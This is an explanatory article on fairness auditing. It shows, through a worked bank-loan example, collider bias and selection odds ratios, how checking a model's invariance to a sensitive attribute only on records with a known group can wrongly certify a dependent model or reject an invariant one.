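# Why checking a model's invariance only on records with a known sensitive attribute can certify a model that is not invariant

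## What does it mean for a model to be invariant to a sensitive attribute?

A machine learning model is invariant to a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, when what it computes about people carries no statistical information about that attribute. Banks, employers and hospitals use models to predict an outcome, Y, from the features, X, on a person's record. For example, a bank's model might predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The sensitive attribute, A, is the group membership that the result should not depend on. Developers can train a model for invariance and auditors can test for it, but both need to know each person's group, and many records lack this information. They usually train and test on only the records that include it. A model can pass such a test and still depend on A in the population as a whole.

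Deleting A from the inputs does not make a model invariant, because other features often predict A and the model can pick it up indirectly from them (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). For example, a postcode in a segregated city reveals a lot about race.

The requirement therefore applies to what the model computes from X. A model typically turns X into a representation, h, and then turns h into a prediction. The representation may be a long vector inside a neural network, a single credit score, or one bit that means approve or refuse. Imposing the requirement on h also covers any prediction that uses h alone, because such a prediction has the same distribution in each group if h does, as *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) points out.

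### Two versions of the requirement

Invariance here means statistical independence of h and A. One version asks for independence outright:

P(h | A = 1) = P(h | A = 0)

When h is the decision itself, this is *demographic parity*: the model approves the same share of each group. The other version asks for independence only among people with the same true outcome:

P(h | A = 1, Y = y) = P(h | A = 0, Y = y), for every y

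Hardt and colleagues proposed a criterion called *equalized odds*. When both the decision and the outcome are yes-or-no, it requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups defined by the sensitive attribute. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of eventual repayers whom the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of eventual defaulters whom it approves.

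Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for a loan. In group 0, 60 would repay it, and in group 1, 30 would. Here are two possible approval rules.

| | Group 0 (60 repayers, 40 defaulters) | Group 1 (30 repayers, 70 defaulters) |
|---|---|---|
| Parity rule approves | 45 repayers, 0 defaulters | 30 repayers, 15 defaulters |
| Odds rule approves | 48 repayers, 4 defaulters | 24 repayers, 7 defaulters |

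The parity rule approves 45% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. It fails equalized odds because it approves 75% of the repayers in group 0 and all of those in group 1. The odds rule approves 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It fails demographic parity because it approves 52% of group 0 and 31% of group 1.

No useful rule could satisfy equalized odds and also approve both groups at the same rate here. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A group's approval rate is its share of repayers times the true positive rate, plus its share of defaulters times the false positive rate. Since 60% of one group and 30% of the other repay, the approval rates can match only if the true and false positive rates are equal, which would make approval unrelated to repayment.

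Hardt and colleagues think parity is the wrong choice. It rules out even a perfect predictor, which in this example would approve 60 people in one group and 30 in the other. It also lets a bank choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other as long as the approval percentages match, as the parity rule partly does here by approving 15 defaulters in group 1. A defender of parity can reply that equalized odds treats the recorded outcomes as correct, though past discrimination may have shaped them too. Missing group data is a problem under either definition.

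Both definitions are relative to a population. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) says that a classifier satisfies parity or equalized odds "under a distribution over (X,A,Y)". The same classifier can satisfy a requirement among all of a bank's applicants and fail it among those who filled in an optional form.

### Reasons for wanting invariance

The first reason is equal treatment. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* describes demographic parity as a stronger version of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment practice, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. The odds rule would fail even that weaker standard, since 31% is about 60% of 52%. Under equalized odds, equal treatment instead means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group.

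The other reason to want invariance is to keep a model accurate when it is used on a new population. *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data* (Goldstein, Puli and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of diabetes, which is associated with high body mass index in the United States but also occurs frequently at low and average body mass in India and Taiwan. A model that relies on the American pattern will do worse there. The paper also cites a constructed case in which a model's accuracy drops from 80% in training to 40% in testing because the link between the attribute and the outcome has changed, even though the attribute was never an input.

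Independence of h and A given Y protects against this failure. Suppose the mix of groups within each outcome changes from one population to the next, but the outcome stays equally common and people with a given outcome and group keep the same distribution of features. A model that satisfies the independence then predicts equally well in all of these populations, so a developer can trust performance measured in one to hold in the others. The guarantee does not cover other kinds of change, and it requires independence over the full population.

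### Three ways to measure and enforce it

Comparing group rates is the simplest method, and it is enough when h takes only a few values. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) uses the standard formulas. The demographic parity gap is the highest positive-prediction rate in any group minus the lowest. The equalized odds gap is the difference in true positive rates or the difference in false positive rates, whichever is larger. The odds rule has a demographic parity gap of 21 points and an equalized odds gap of zero, while the parity rule has a demographic parity gap of zero and an equalized odds gap of 25 points.

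Rates are little help when h is a vector of several hundred numbers. For that case there is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, a distance between two whole distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008), in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem*, developed it into a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The calculation starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two values of h are. The popular Gaussian kernel gives 1 to identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Write h₁ and h₁′ for the representations of two random members of group 1, h₀ and h₀′ for those of two random members of group 0, and E for an average over such draws. Then

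MMD = E[k(h₁, h₁′)] + E[k(h₀, h₀′)] − 2 E[k(h₁, h₀)]

The first term is the average similarity between two members of group 1, and the second is the same for group 0. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a member of one group and a member of the other. If h has the same distribution in both groups, a mixed pair is on average as similar as a pair from within a group, and everything cancels to zero. The converse, that zero means identical distributions, depends on the kernel. It holds for the Gaussian kernel and fails for the linear one, as Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, note. (Gretton and colleagues call the quantity above the squared MMD and keep the plain name for its square root. Zero means the same thing either way.)

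We can compute the MMD for the odds rule by hand, using a kernel that is 1 when two people get the same decision and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.5008 for two members of group 0, 0.31² + 0.69² = 0.5722 for two members of group 1, and 0.52 × 0.31 + 0.48 × 0.69 = 0.4924 for a mixed pair. The MMD is 0.0882, which is twice the square of the 21-point gap in approval rates.

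To enforce invariance, developers subtract a multiple of the MMD from the objective that training maximises. In the version Goldstein and colleagues start from, the objective rewards predicting Y and penalises the MMD between groups. They compute the MMD separately for each value of Y to get equalized odds. The weight on the penalty sets how much accuracy to give up for independence.

*Adversarial removal* replaces the formula with a second model. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), one network produces h, and another, the adversary, learns to predict A from it. The first network is trained both to predict Y and to make the adversary wrong. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) does this by changing how the adversary's errors are used. Those errors produce a correction that would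 normally make A easier to predict from h. The method reverses the correction's sign before it reaches the layers that compute h, so those layers learn to make A harder to predict. Against the odds rule, the best possible adversary guesses group 0 for every approval and group 1 for every refusal. It gets 52 + 69 of the 200 applicants right, or 60.5%, compared with 50% for coin-tossing.

An adversary's failure to predict A is limited evidence of invariance, because a better adversary might have succeeded. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) attributes the difficulty of training a good adversary to the fact that h keeps changing while the adversary trains. It therefore considers only logistic regression adversaries, for which training provably finds the best one. This sets a real limit on how much any logistic regression can learn about A, though a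 more flexible predictor might learn more.

All three methods require each person's group, so none of them can use a record without A. A group rate is the share of a group's members who are approved. The averages in the MMD run over pairs whose groups are known, and the adversary's error is the mismatch between its guess and the true A. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) write that group fairness measures in general need complete demographic information in both training and evaluation.

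Developers commonly count records without a group label towards accuracy but leave them out of the fairness term. *FairSplit* (2026) reports the effect of doing this on a benchmark of celebrity photographs. Without fairness training, the gap in positive-prediction rates was 52.8 points. Fairness training reduced it to 21.8 when 10% of the group labels were missing, but only to 46.5 when 70% were. On census data about income, Beutel and colleagues found that 500 labelled examples, or 1.5% of the training set, were enough to have a significant effect on the gaps between men and women. In both experiments the researchers decided which records had labels, whereas in practice that is decided by the people on the records and the institutions that keep them.

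### Records that do not state the group

Law and privacy keep many institutions from asking people about sensitive attributes. For example, the EU's data protection regulation restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, and Wang and colleagues describe US rules under which creditors are expected to ensure fairness without collecting an applicant's race or sex. When institutions do ask, some people refuse to answer, and some answers are lost or garbled because of poor record keeping.

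The observation indicator, written O, keeps track of this. It is 1 if a record states the person's group (a known-group record) and 0 if it does not (an unknown-group record). Someone with O = 0 still belongs to a group, and the model still makes decisions about them. What matters is how O relates to everything else, and there are three possibilities:

- *Missing completely at random*: O is independent of everything else in the data. A clinic whose scanner jams now and then, and eats the page with the ethnicity question whoever filled it in, comes close.
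- *Ignorable missingness*: O may depend on X and Y, which the records give for everyone, but among people with the same X and Y it is independent of A. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, offer the example of applicants with more education being readier to disclose. The missingness is ignorable if, among applicants with otherwise identical records, every group discloses equally often.
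- *Non-ignorable missingness*: O depends on A even among people with the same X and Y. Members of a minority who fear discrimination may leave the box blank more often than majority applicants with identical records.

Statisticians usually call the second kind "missing at random", a confusing name because the values can be missing quite systematically, and the third "missing not at random". He and colleagues consider the first kind "nearly impossible" when disclosure is voluntary and the third quite likely. The data cannot settle that judgement, because nobody can determine from a dataset whether its values are missing at random, as Witte, Foraita and Didelez (2021) note in *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data*. Here, the test would compare how often each group leaves the question blank, but the groups of the people who left it blank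 are the missing data.

*Positivity* is a separate condition, which requires that people with every combination of X and Y have a nonzero chance of having their group recorded. A bank whose online form omits the ethnicity question violates it. The missingness may be ignorable, since it depends only on how the person applied, but the bank has no online applicant's ethnicity on record.

The *known-group check* is any of the three measures applied to the known-group records alone. For demographic parity, it tests whether

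P(h | A = 1, O = 1) = P(h | A = 0, O = 1)

and for equalized odds it adds Y = y to the conditions on both sides. Beutel and colleagues observed something similar with outcomes. When they trained the adversary only on people with one outcome, they got independence among people with that outcome. An adversary trained on known-group records likewise pushes towards independence given O = 1, and Goldstein and colleagues show that the MMD penalty does the same. The original requirement has no O in it. It concerns the *population gap*, the difference between groups in the distribution of h over all records. If the data are missing completely at random the two conditions coincide, because the known-group records are then a fair sample of each group. Neither of the other two kinds of missingness guarantees this.

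The difference matters most when someone turns the result into a *certificate*, which is a statement, from a test or a proof, that a model's dependence on A is zero or below a stated limit. Certificates need care even when no values are missing. Liu and Gandy warn that a test may find no difference between two distributions because it had too little data. Their tests instead assume that the distance between the distributions is at least some chosen margin, and conclude that it is smaller only when the evidence is strong enough. An auditor who runs such a test on known-group records gets a sound limit on the dependence given O = 1. Collecting more such records will tighten that limit, but it still won't be a limit on the population gap.

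## How can a model pass on records with a known group and fail on the whole population?

A model can pass the known-group check and fail in the population when the share of people with h = 1 in each group differs between the records that state a group and the whole population. This can happen even if no one treats the groups differently. In the example below, a bank asks everyone the same question, and people in the same situation answer it equally often regardless of group.

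### A bank with 10,000 applicants

Suppose 5,000 people from group a and 5,000 from group b apply to a bank for a loan. The bank's model looks at one recorded feature, whether the applicant already has a savings account there, and approves those who have one. So h is a single bit that equals 1 if the applicant has an account and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 for 35% of group a and 65% of group b, so the population gap is 30 points.

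People can apply online or at a branch. In group a, 80% apply online, and in group b, 20% do. Within each group, the choice is independent of h.

The bank asks about group membership after the decision, and how it asks depends on the channel and the decision. Online, approved applicants see the question while they set up the loan, and 90% answer it. Refused applicants get an emailed survey, and 30% return it. At a branch, refused applicants go through a form that includes the question with an adviser, and 90% answer it. Approved applicants take home a reply card, and 30% send it back. These response rates are the same for both groups.

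| Group and decision | Everyone | Online | Branch | Known-group records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, h = 1 | 1,750 | 1,400 | 350 | 1,260 + 105 = 1,365 |
| a, h = 0 | 3,250 | 2,600 | 650 | 780 + 585 = 1,365 |
| b, h = 1 | 3,250 | 650 | 2,600 | 585 + 780 = 1,365 |
| b, h = 0 | 1,750 | 350 | 1,400 | 105 + 1,260 = 1,365 |

In the top row, 1,400 of the 1,750 approved people in group a applied online, and 90% of them, or 1,260, answered the question. Another 350 went to a branch, and 30% of those, or 105, sent back the card. That gives 1,365 known-group records. The other rows reach the same total by different routes. (These are expected counts. In a real batch of applications each would be off by a couple of dozen.)

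The known-group check therefore counts 1,365 approvals among 2,730 people in each group. This gives both groups an approval rate of 50%, when the true rates are 35% for group a and 65% for group b.

Changing how invariance is measured does not help. With the kernel from the earlier lending example, the MMD is zero on the known-group records and 0.18 on all 10,000 people. The best adversary for the whole population guesses group b when h = 1 and group a when h = 0. It guesses correctly for 65% of all people, but for only 50% of those in the known-group records, which is no better than chance.

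A more careful test doesn't reveal the problem either. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference in approval rates, computed on the known-group records, runs from about −2.7 to +2.7 percentage points. An auditor could truthfully certify that the gap among those records is below 3 points. With a hundred times as many applicants, the interval would shrink to about a quarter of a point on either side of zero.

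The gap is entirely among the 4,540 people whose records do not state a group. Among them, h = 1 for 17% of group a and 83% of group b, a difference of 66 points. The bank can't see this difference because it can't sort these people into groups. It can see only that half of them have h = 1, the same share as among the known-group records.

The application channel causes the distortion, because most of group a applies online, where approved people answer more often, and most of group b applies at a branch, where refused people answer more often. The probability that an approved person in group a has a known group is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. For a refused person in group a, it is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. In group b the two figures are reversed. The known-group records therefore keep most of group a's approvals and most of group b's refusals, which raises group a's apparent approval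 rate and lowers group b's until the two rates are equal.

An auditor who compared the known-group and unknown-group records one column at a time would see no sign that the missing answers come from unusual people. The bank knows the group for 54.6% of approved applicants, 54.6% of refused applicants, and 54.6% of people in each channel. The share is also 54.6% within each group, though the bank can't confirm that. Only a table that crosses the decision with the channel shows the difference between 90% and 30%.

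The trouble comes from which answers are missing, not how many. If the bank had lost the same number of answers completely at random, the known-group records would show 35% against 65%, give or take sampling error.

### The same forms with other models

Suppose the bank keeps its forms but changes its model. The response rates still depend on the channel and the decision in the same way, but the bank now approves different people. The table adds two such models to the original.

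| True approval rates (a, b) | Rates in known-group records (a, b) | Verdict of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 35%, 65% | 50%, 50% | No gap, though group b is 30 points ahead |
| 40%, 60% | 55.3%, 44.7% | Group a 10.6 points ahead, though group b is 20 points ahead |
| 50%, 50% | 65%, 35% | Group a 30 points ahead, though there is no gap |

The model that approves 40% of group a and 60% of group b appears to favour group a when it is checked only on records with a known group. In group a, it approves 2,000 people and refuses 3,000. The group is known for 78% of those approved (1,560 people) and 42% of those refused (1,260 people), so the apparent approval rate is 1,560 out of 2,820, or 55.3%. The corresponding calculation for group b gives 44.7%. A bank that trusted this result might try to help group b, which the model already favours.

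The check gives a false alarm for the model that approves half of each group, showing a 30-point gap even though the model satisfies demographic parity exactly. The model would also seem to break the four-fifths rule, since group b's apparent approval rate is only 54% of group a's.

If the bank used the check to choose among the three models, it would rank them backwards, putting the model with the largest population gap first and the invariant model last.

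The exact tie at 50% depends on well-chosen numbers, but audits allow some tolerance, so a near tie is enough. Suppose the auditor accepts any measured gap under 5 points, and take models whose approval rates for groups a and b add up to 100%, such as 36% and 64%. With these forms, every such model with a true gap between about 26 and 34 points in favour of group b passes, while the invariant model fails. A developer who trains a model to pass the check is also, in effect, searching for such ties.

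Epidemiologists call this problem *collider bias*. A collider is a variable that two others both influence, and looking only at people with one value of it can distort the relationship between the other two. Here the collider is O, which depends on h directly and on the group through the channel. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) explain in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* that this kind of selection can create an association that does not exist in the population, or weaken, inflate or reverse one that does.

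Griffith and colleagues' main example concerns ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs. In data from a British symptom-tracking app, people who took these drugs were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection based on their symptoms. Among users who had taken a COVID-19 test, however, the drugs appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the two sets of users were selected differently, but they could not confirm this because nobody had figures for the whole population. In the bank example, we can confirm the effect of selection from the full table.

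Similar failures occur when more than the group label is missing. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, study lenders whose data cover only people who got a loan in the past. The same features affect the earlier decision and the new model's prediction, so the model's approval rate among a group's past borrowers generally differs from its rate among all the group's applicants. They conclude that an algorithm that enforces demographic parity on such data will not achieve it in the general population.

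Existing fairness methods were also tested on incomplete training data. One was meant to equalise the rate of positive predictions across groups on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending. It left a gap of 2.3 points on the training data and one of 26.5 points in the opposite direction on the test data.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which outcomes are missing. A lender sees repayment only for the people it accepts, and a policy tuned to look fair among them can hide the true disparity.

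The loan applicants in the bank example are a milder case, because the bank has their features and decisions and lacks only the sensitive attribute. This makes the failure easier to overlook, since the bank does have data on every applicant.

In all of these cases, what the result means depends on the choice of population. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, use the term *reference population* for the people on whom an auditor would ideally measure fairness, and argue that it should at least be the population on which the model is used. For the bank, that means all 10,000 applicants. Of the 14 benchmark datasets they examined, 85% had some form of selection bias, which includes covering only part of the population or recording outcomes for only some people.

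Fawkes and colleagues mention a firm with such a reputation that women know not to apply. Its hiring rates could look fair among applicants, so there can be reasons to look beyond them.

### Neither kind of independence implies the other

Goldstein and colleagues prove the general point in their Proposition 2. It concerns independence among people with the same outcome, the version behind equalized odds, and it has two halves:

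- For some distributions of X, Y, A and O, there is an h that is independent of A given Y = y, but not given Y = y and O = 1.
- For some distributions of X, Y, A and O, there is an h that is independent of A given Y = y and O = 1, but not given Y = y.

Training against an MMD computed on known-group records can reject a model that is truly invariant. A developer who relies on the same MMD can also wrongly conclude that a model is invariant.

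These are existence claims, so one example is enough to prove each half. The bank's models provide those examples for demographic parity. They also provide them for equalized odds if all 10,000 applicants would repay, because equalized odds is the same as demographic parity when everyone has the same outcome. Goldstein and colleagues use different constructions.

**An invariant model that looks dependent.** In this proof the attribute is a number, such as age measured from the average. Draw Y, A and a noise term e independently from normal distributions centred on zero, and give each person two features:

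X₁ = Y − A + e

X₂ = Y + A

Let h be the sum of the features. The attribute A cancels, leaving h = 2Y + e. Among people with the same Y, only e makes h vary, and e is independent of A. So h is independent of A given Y.

Suppose a record includes A exactly when h < 0 or A < 0. This rule depends only on X and Y, because X₂ − Y equals A. The attribute is then known for everyone with A below zero, but for people with A at or above zero it is known only when h is negative.

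Among people with Y = 0, half have a negative h at every value of A. In the known-attribute records, the share is still half for people with A below zero but 100% for everyone else, so the check shows a strong dependence on A that doesn't exist in the whole population.

Griffith and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, using a simplified picture of British COVID-19 testing in early 2020. Suppose the only people tested are health workers and members of the public whose symptoms are bad enough for hospital. The data then include health workers with mild symptoms, but no one else with mild symptoms. Health workers therefore seem to have milder disease in the data, even if they actually fall more seriously ill than other people because they are exposed to more virus.

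**A dependent model that looks invariant.** Here A is a group again, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and Y comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The features are

X₁ = Y − A

X₂ = Y + A

Let h = 1 when X₁ is at least zero, which happens when Y is at least A. For someone with Y between 0 and 1, h = 1 if they belong to group 0, because Y exceeds A, and h = 0 if they belong to group 1, because Y is less than A. So h determines the group for these people, who make up about a third of the population.

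Suppose a record includes the group exactly when h = 1. Then h = 1 for every record with a known group. A constant is independent of any variable, so h is independent of A given Y and O = 1.

The logic is sound, but this example probably wouldn't fool a careful auditor. Nobody in group 1 with Y between 0 and 1 has a known group, so the auditor has no one to compare with group 0 at the outcomes where the model goes wrong. If the auditor pools all outcomes, both groups can be compared, but the auditor finds h = 1 for 100% of each group, when the true figures are 50% and 16%. A sample in which everyone has h = 1 should make anyone suspicious, whereas the bank's known-group table looks ordinary because half of each group is approved.

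### The failure does not need extreme missingness

In both proofs, X and Y completely determine whether a record states the attribute, which violates positivity. Goldstein and colleagues assume positivity for the estimators they later develop, so their counterexamples fall outside the setting in which they propose to repair the check.

In the proofs, unlike in most real records, you can also calculate the missing attribute from the rest of the record. It equals X₂ − Y in the proof with the numerical attribute and (X₂ − X₁)/2 in the proof with two groups.

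The check can certify a model that is not invariant even when every kind of person has a fair chance of having a known group, a case Proposition 2 does not settle. In the bank example, every combination of decision and channel has a response rate of at least 30%, so positivity holds, yet the model passes the check without being invariant.

The missingness is ignorable as well. Among approved online applicants, the bank knows the group of 1,260 out of 1,400 people in group a and 585 out of 650 in group b, which is 90% of each. The two groups also have equal rates within each of the other three combinations. The bank can't determine an applicant's group from the record, since 68% of approved online applicants belong to group a and 32% to group b.

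Ignorability does not rescue the check because it holds only among people with the same decision and channel. The check ignores the channel and compares whole groups. (A simulation by Goldstein and colleagues also makes an invariant representation look dependent, although everyone in it has at least a 20% chance of a known attribute.)

Medical researchers face the same problem when some records do not say whether a patient had the treatment or exposure under study. *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference* (2026) uses simulations to test an analysis that drops those records. The analysis performed well when exposures were missing completely at random, but it was biased in several settings where they were only "missing at random", a weaker condition. It used a *doubly robust* method, which is designed to tolerate a mistake in one of its two underlying models, but this did not protect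 it from the bias caused by dropping records.

The check can fail with even less missing data. Suppose the bank improves its surveys and reply cards so that 60% of people return them instead of 30%, and nothing else about the forms changes. The check then gives approval rates of 40.7% and 59.3% for the original model, a gap of 18.7 points instead of the true 30, so that model no longer passes. But a model that approves 44% of group a and 56% of group b passes, because it leaves exactly 1,848 known-group records in every cell of the table. The check therefore misses its 12-point gap, even though the bank now knows the group of 74% of its applicants.

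## Which patterns of missing group data make the check misleading?

The known-group check is misleading when the chance that a record includes the person's group depends jointly on h and A. If that chance depends only on the group, the check gives the right answer. If it depends only on h, the check can still detect whether a gap exists, but may get its size wrong. For binary h and two groups, a short formula covers all these cases.

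### The selection odds ratio

The formula uses a group's odds of approval, which are its number of approvals divided by its number of refusals. In the bank example, the odds are 1,750/3,250 = 0.54 for group a and 3,250/1,750 = 1.86 for group b. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.29. An odds ratio of 1 would mean both groups have the same approval rate, which is demographic parity.

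Write r(h, A) for the *recording rate*, P(O = 1 | h, A), which is the share of people with a given decision and group whose records state the group. The number of known-group records in any row of the bank's table is the number of people in that row times their recording rate. Moving from all applicants to the known-group records therefore multiplies group a's odds by r(1, a)/r(0, a) and group b's odds by r(1, b)/r(0, b). Dividing one group's odds by the other's gives

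known-group odds ratio = true odds ratio × selection odds ratio

where

selection odds ratio = [r(1, a) × r(0, b)] / [r(0, a) × r(1, b)]

The bank records group for 78% of approved people in group a and of refused people in group b, and for 42% of everyone else. The selection odds ratio is therefore (0.78 × 0.78)/(0.42 × 0.42) = 3.45. The model's true odds ratio is 0.29, so its known-group odds ratio is 0.29 × 3.45 = 1 and it passes. The invariant model's true odds ratio is 1, so its known-group odds ratio is 3.45 and it fails.

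The formula does not depend on how much data is missing overall, so losing half of the known-group records at random would leave the selection odds ratio at 3.45. For equalized odds, the same formula applies separately to people with each outcome.

Epidemiologists have long known this result, because their studies often cover only some of the people they want to learn about. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, prove it in a few lines and describe it as well known. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, trace the underlying idea to work from 1977.

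### Safe and unsafe patterns

The selection odds ratio is 1 whenever the recording rate is the product of a factor that depends only on h and a factor that depends only on A. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, explain how this can happen in a medical study. People with the disease may be harder to follow up, and people with a high exposure may be less likely to have it recorded. If the two losses happen independently, the odds ratio among the complete records is still right.

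A bank could get the same pattern by posting everyone a letter asking which group they belong to. Suppose 80% of approved applicants and 40% of refused ones open the letter, and of those who open it, 90% of group a and 60% of group b answer. The table compares this pattern with four others. It gives the recording rates for approved and refused people in group a, then in group b. The last two columns show what the check would find for an invariant model that approves 50% of each group, and for the original model, which approves 35% of group a and 65% of group b.

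| Recording depends on | Recording rates | Selection odds ratio | Invariant model (a, b) | Original model (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group alone | 80%, 80%, 40%, 40% | 1 | 50%, 50% | 35%, 65% |
| Decision alone | 90%, 30%, 90%, 30% | 1 | 75%, 75% | 61.8%, 84.8% |
| Both, as a product (the letter) | 72%, 36%, 48%, 24% | 1 | 66.7%, 66.7% | 51.9%, 78.8% |
| Both, as a sum | 90%, 60%, 60%, 30% | 0.75 | 60%, 66.7% | 44.7%, 78.8% |
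| Both, as in the bank example | 78%, 42%, 42%, 78% | 3.45 | 65%, 35% | 50%, 50% |

The check misleads in the "sum" row, where the invariant model appears to favour group b by 6.7 points. Approval adds 30 points to the recording rate in both groups, and membership of group a adds 30 points whatever the decision, so their effects are additive. But the formula is multiplicative, and on that scale the two factors interact. Jiang and Ding show that if both factors push the recording rate in the same direction and their effects add, the known-group odds ratio cannot exceed the true one.

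An auditor can conclude more from some rows with a selection odds ratio of 1 than from others. If recording depends on the group alone, the known-group records are a fair sample of each group, so the approval rates are correct. If recording depends on the decision alone, only the odds ratio is correct, and the original model's 30-point gap in approval rates shrinks to 23 points.

The measured gap can shrink much further. Suppose a model approves 60% of group a and 80% of group b, and the bank learns the group of 90% of the people it approves but only 3% of those it refuses. The known-group approval rates are then 97.8% and 99.2%. On these records the model meets both a 5-point tolerance and the four-fifths rule, but across all applicants it fails both, since the gap is 20 points and 60% is only three-quarters of 80%. Gkatzionis and colleagues confirm that without an interaction the odds ratio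 is unbiased, but a ratio of two rates generally is not.

The formula also applies only when every recording rate is above zero. Goldstein and colleagues' construction, which makes a dependent model look invariant by recording the group exactly when h = 1, violates this condition. Recording depends on h alone, but the rate is zero for everyone with h = 0, so the selection odds ratio is zero divided by zero.

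The usual classes of missing data don't predict whether the check will mislead. The check is exactly right in the "group alone" row, even though that pattern is non-ignorable, supposedly the worst kind, and it fails on the bank's own pattern, which is ignorable. Tomar found that hiding some group labels changed an audit's recommended method less often than rerunning the audit did. In the harshest settings that kept some labels, people outside the largest group kept theirs a quarter as often as people in it. But that pattern still depends on the group alone, so the finding doesn't show what happens when h and A interact.

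### Scores and vectors

A similar rule holds when h is a score or a vector. If a model is invariant, the records with a known group show no gap exactly when the ratio between the two groups' recording rates is the same at every value of h. For example, group membership may be recorded twice as often for group a as for group b, as long as this is true at low scores as well as high ones.

Gkatzionis and colleagues give the size of the error when scores follow a normal distribution with the same variance in each group. They model the logarithm of the recording rate as a straight line in the score, with a slope that can differ between groups. The error in the difference between the groups' average scores is then the difference in slopes times that variance.

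Suppose group a scores half a standard deviation lower than group b on average. In group b, recording does not depend on the score. In group a, each extra standard deviation multiplies the recording rate by 1.65, which is a slope of 0.5. The known-group averages are then equal. The spreads are equal too, so the two distributions coincide and the MMD is zero. (This can only be approximately true, since a rate that keeps multiplying would eventually pass 100%. It is close if recording rates are low to begin with.)

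### O as a collider

The formula gives the size of the distortion but not its source. To find the source, researchers draw a *missingness graph*, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences and includes O as one of the variables.

First take a safe case. Suppose the bank asks about group membership on the application form, before it makes any decision, and online applicants answer more often than branch applicants. The graph is

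h ← savings account ← A → channel → O

The only path between h and O passes through A, so among people in the same group, h is independent of whether the group is recorded, and the check is exactly right.

The real bank asks after the decision, and the decision affects how it asks. This adds one arrow, from h to O, and creates a second route between A and h:

A → channel → O ← h

Two arrows meet at O, which makes it a collider. A route through a collider carries no association when we look at everyone, but it can carry one when we look only at records with O = 1, where the group is known. Through this route, belonging to group a is associated with approval, because the known-group records keep most of group a's approvals and most of group b's refusals. Through the savings account, belonging to group a is associated with refusal, because fewer people in group a have an account. In the bank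 example, these two associations cancel.

This is *Berkson's paradox*, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in hospital patients in 1946. Jiang and Ding recount his examples of diseases that are unrelated in the population but associated among patients. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hospital admits 1% of people with neither of two diseases, 2% of those with one and 8% of those with both. The selection odds ratio is (8 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 2. If the diseases are unrelated in the population, a doctor who saw only patients would find that having one disease doubles the odds of having the other.

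We can close the open route by holding fixed a variable on it. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, show when this recovers the true odds ratio. They discuss a study that overestimated the effect of oestrogen on endometrial cancer. One suggested explanation was that oestrogen can cause bleeding, and women who noticed bleeding were more likely to see a doctor, so the data contained too many oestrogen users. If that explanation is right, comparing women with the same bleeding status gives the correct odds ratio.

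The bank's auditor needs to hold the channel fixed. Among online applicants with a known group, the odds of approval are 1,260/780 in group a and 585/105 in group b, an odds ratio of 0.29. The odds ratio is also 0.29 among branch applicants. The full gap appears within each channel, even though it vanishes in the pooled records.

A graph can show only that a distortion is possible. For example, the graph for the letter in the table has arrows from both h and A to O, but the letter's selection odds ratio is 1.

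### What an auditor silently assumes

A general condition comes from *causal discovery*, the field that tries to infer causal graphs from data. Its algorithms run many independence tests, and when values are missing, they often run each test only on the records that are complete for the variables in it. The known-group check is also an independence test run on complete records.

Witte and colleagues prove when a true independence survives the procedure. In the terms used here, suppose h and A are independent in the population. Under the assumptions discussed below, they are also independent among the known-group records if and only if at least one of these holds:

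- O is independent of h among people in the same group.
- O is independent of A among people with the same h.

For equalized odds, both conditions apply among people with the same outcome. The first condition is the "group alone" row of the table, and the second is the "decision alone" row.

This result concerns false alarms, but an auditor about to issue a certificate has the opposite worry, that the known-group records show an independence that does not exist in the population. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Missing Data* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that this cannot happen if h and A are independent among the known-group records exactly when they are independent among the unknown-group records, an assumption the paper calls *faithful observability*. The bank's gap is zero among the known-group records and 66 points among the rest, which violates the assumption, so the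 proof does not apply.

The letter also violates it, which is why the letter can preserve independence without meeting either of Witte and colleagues' conditions. With the invariant model, the letter leaves no gap among records with a known group, but a gap of about 10 points among the other records.

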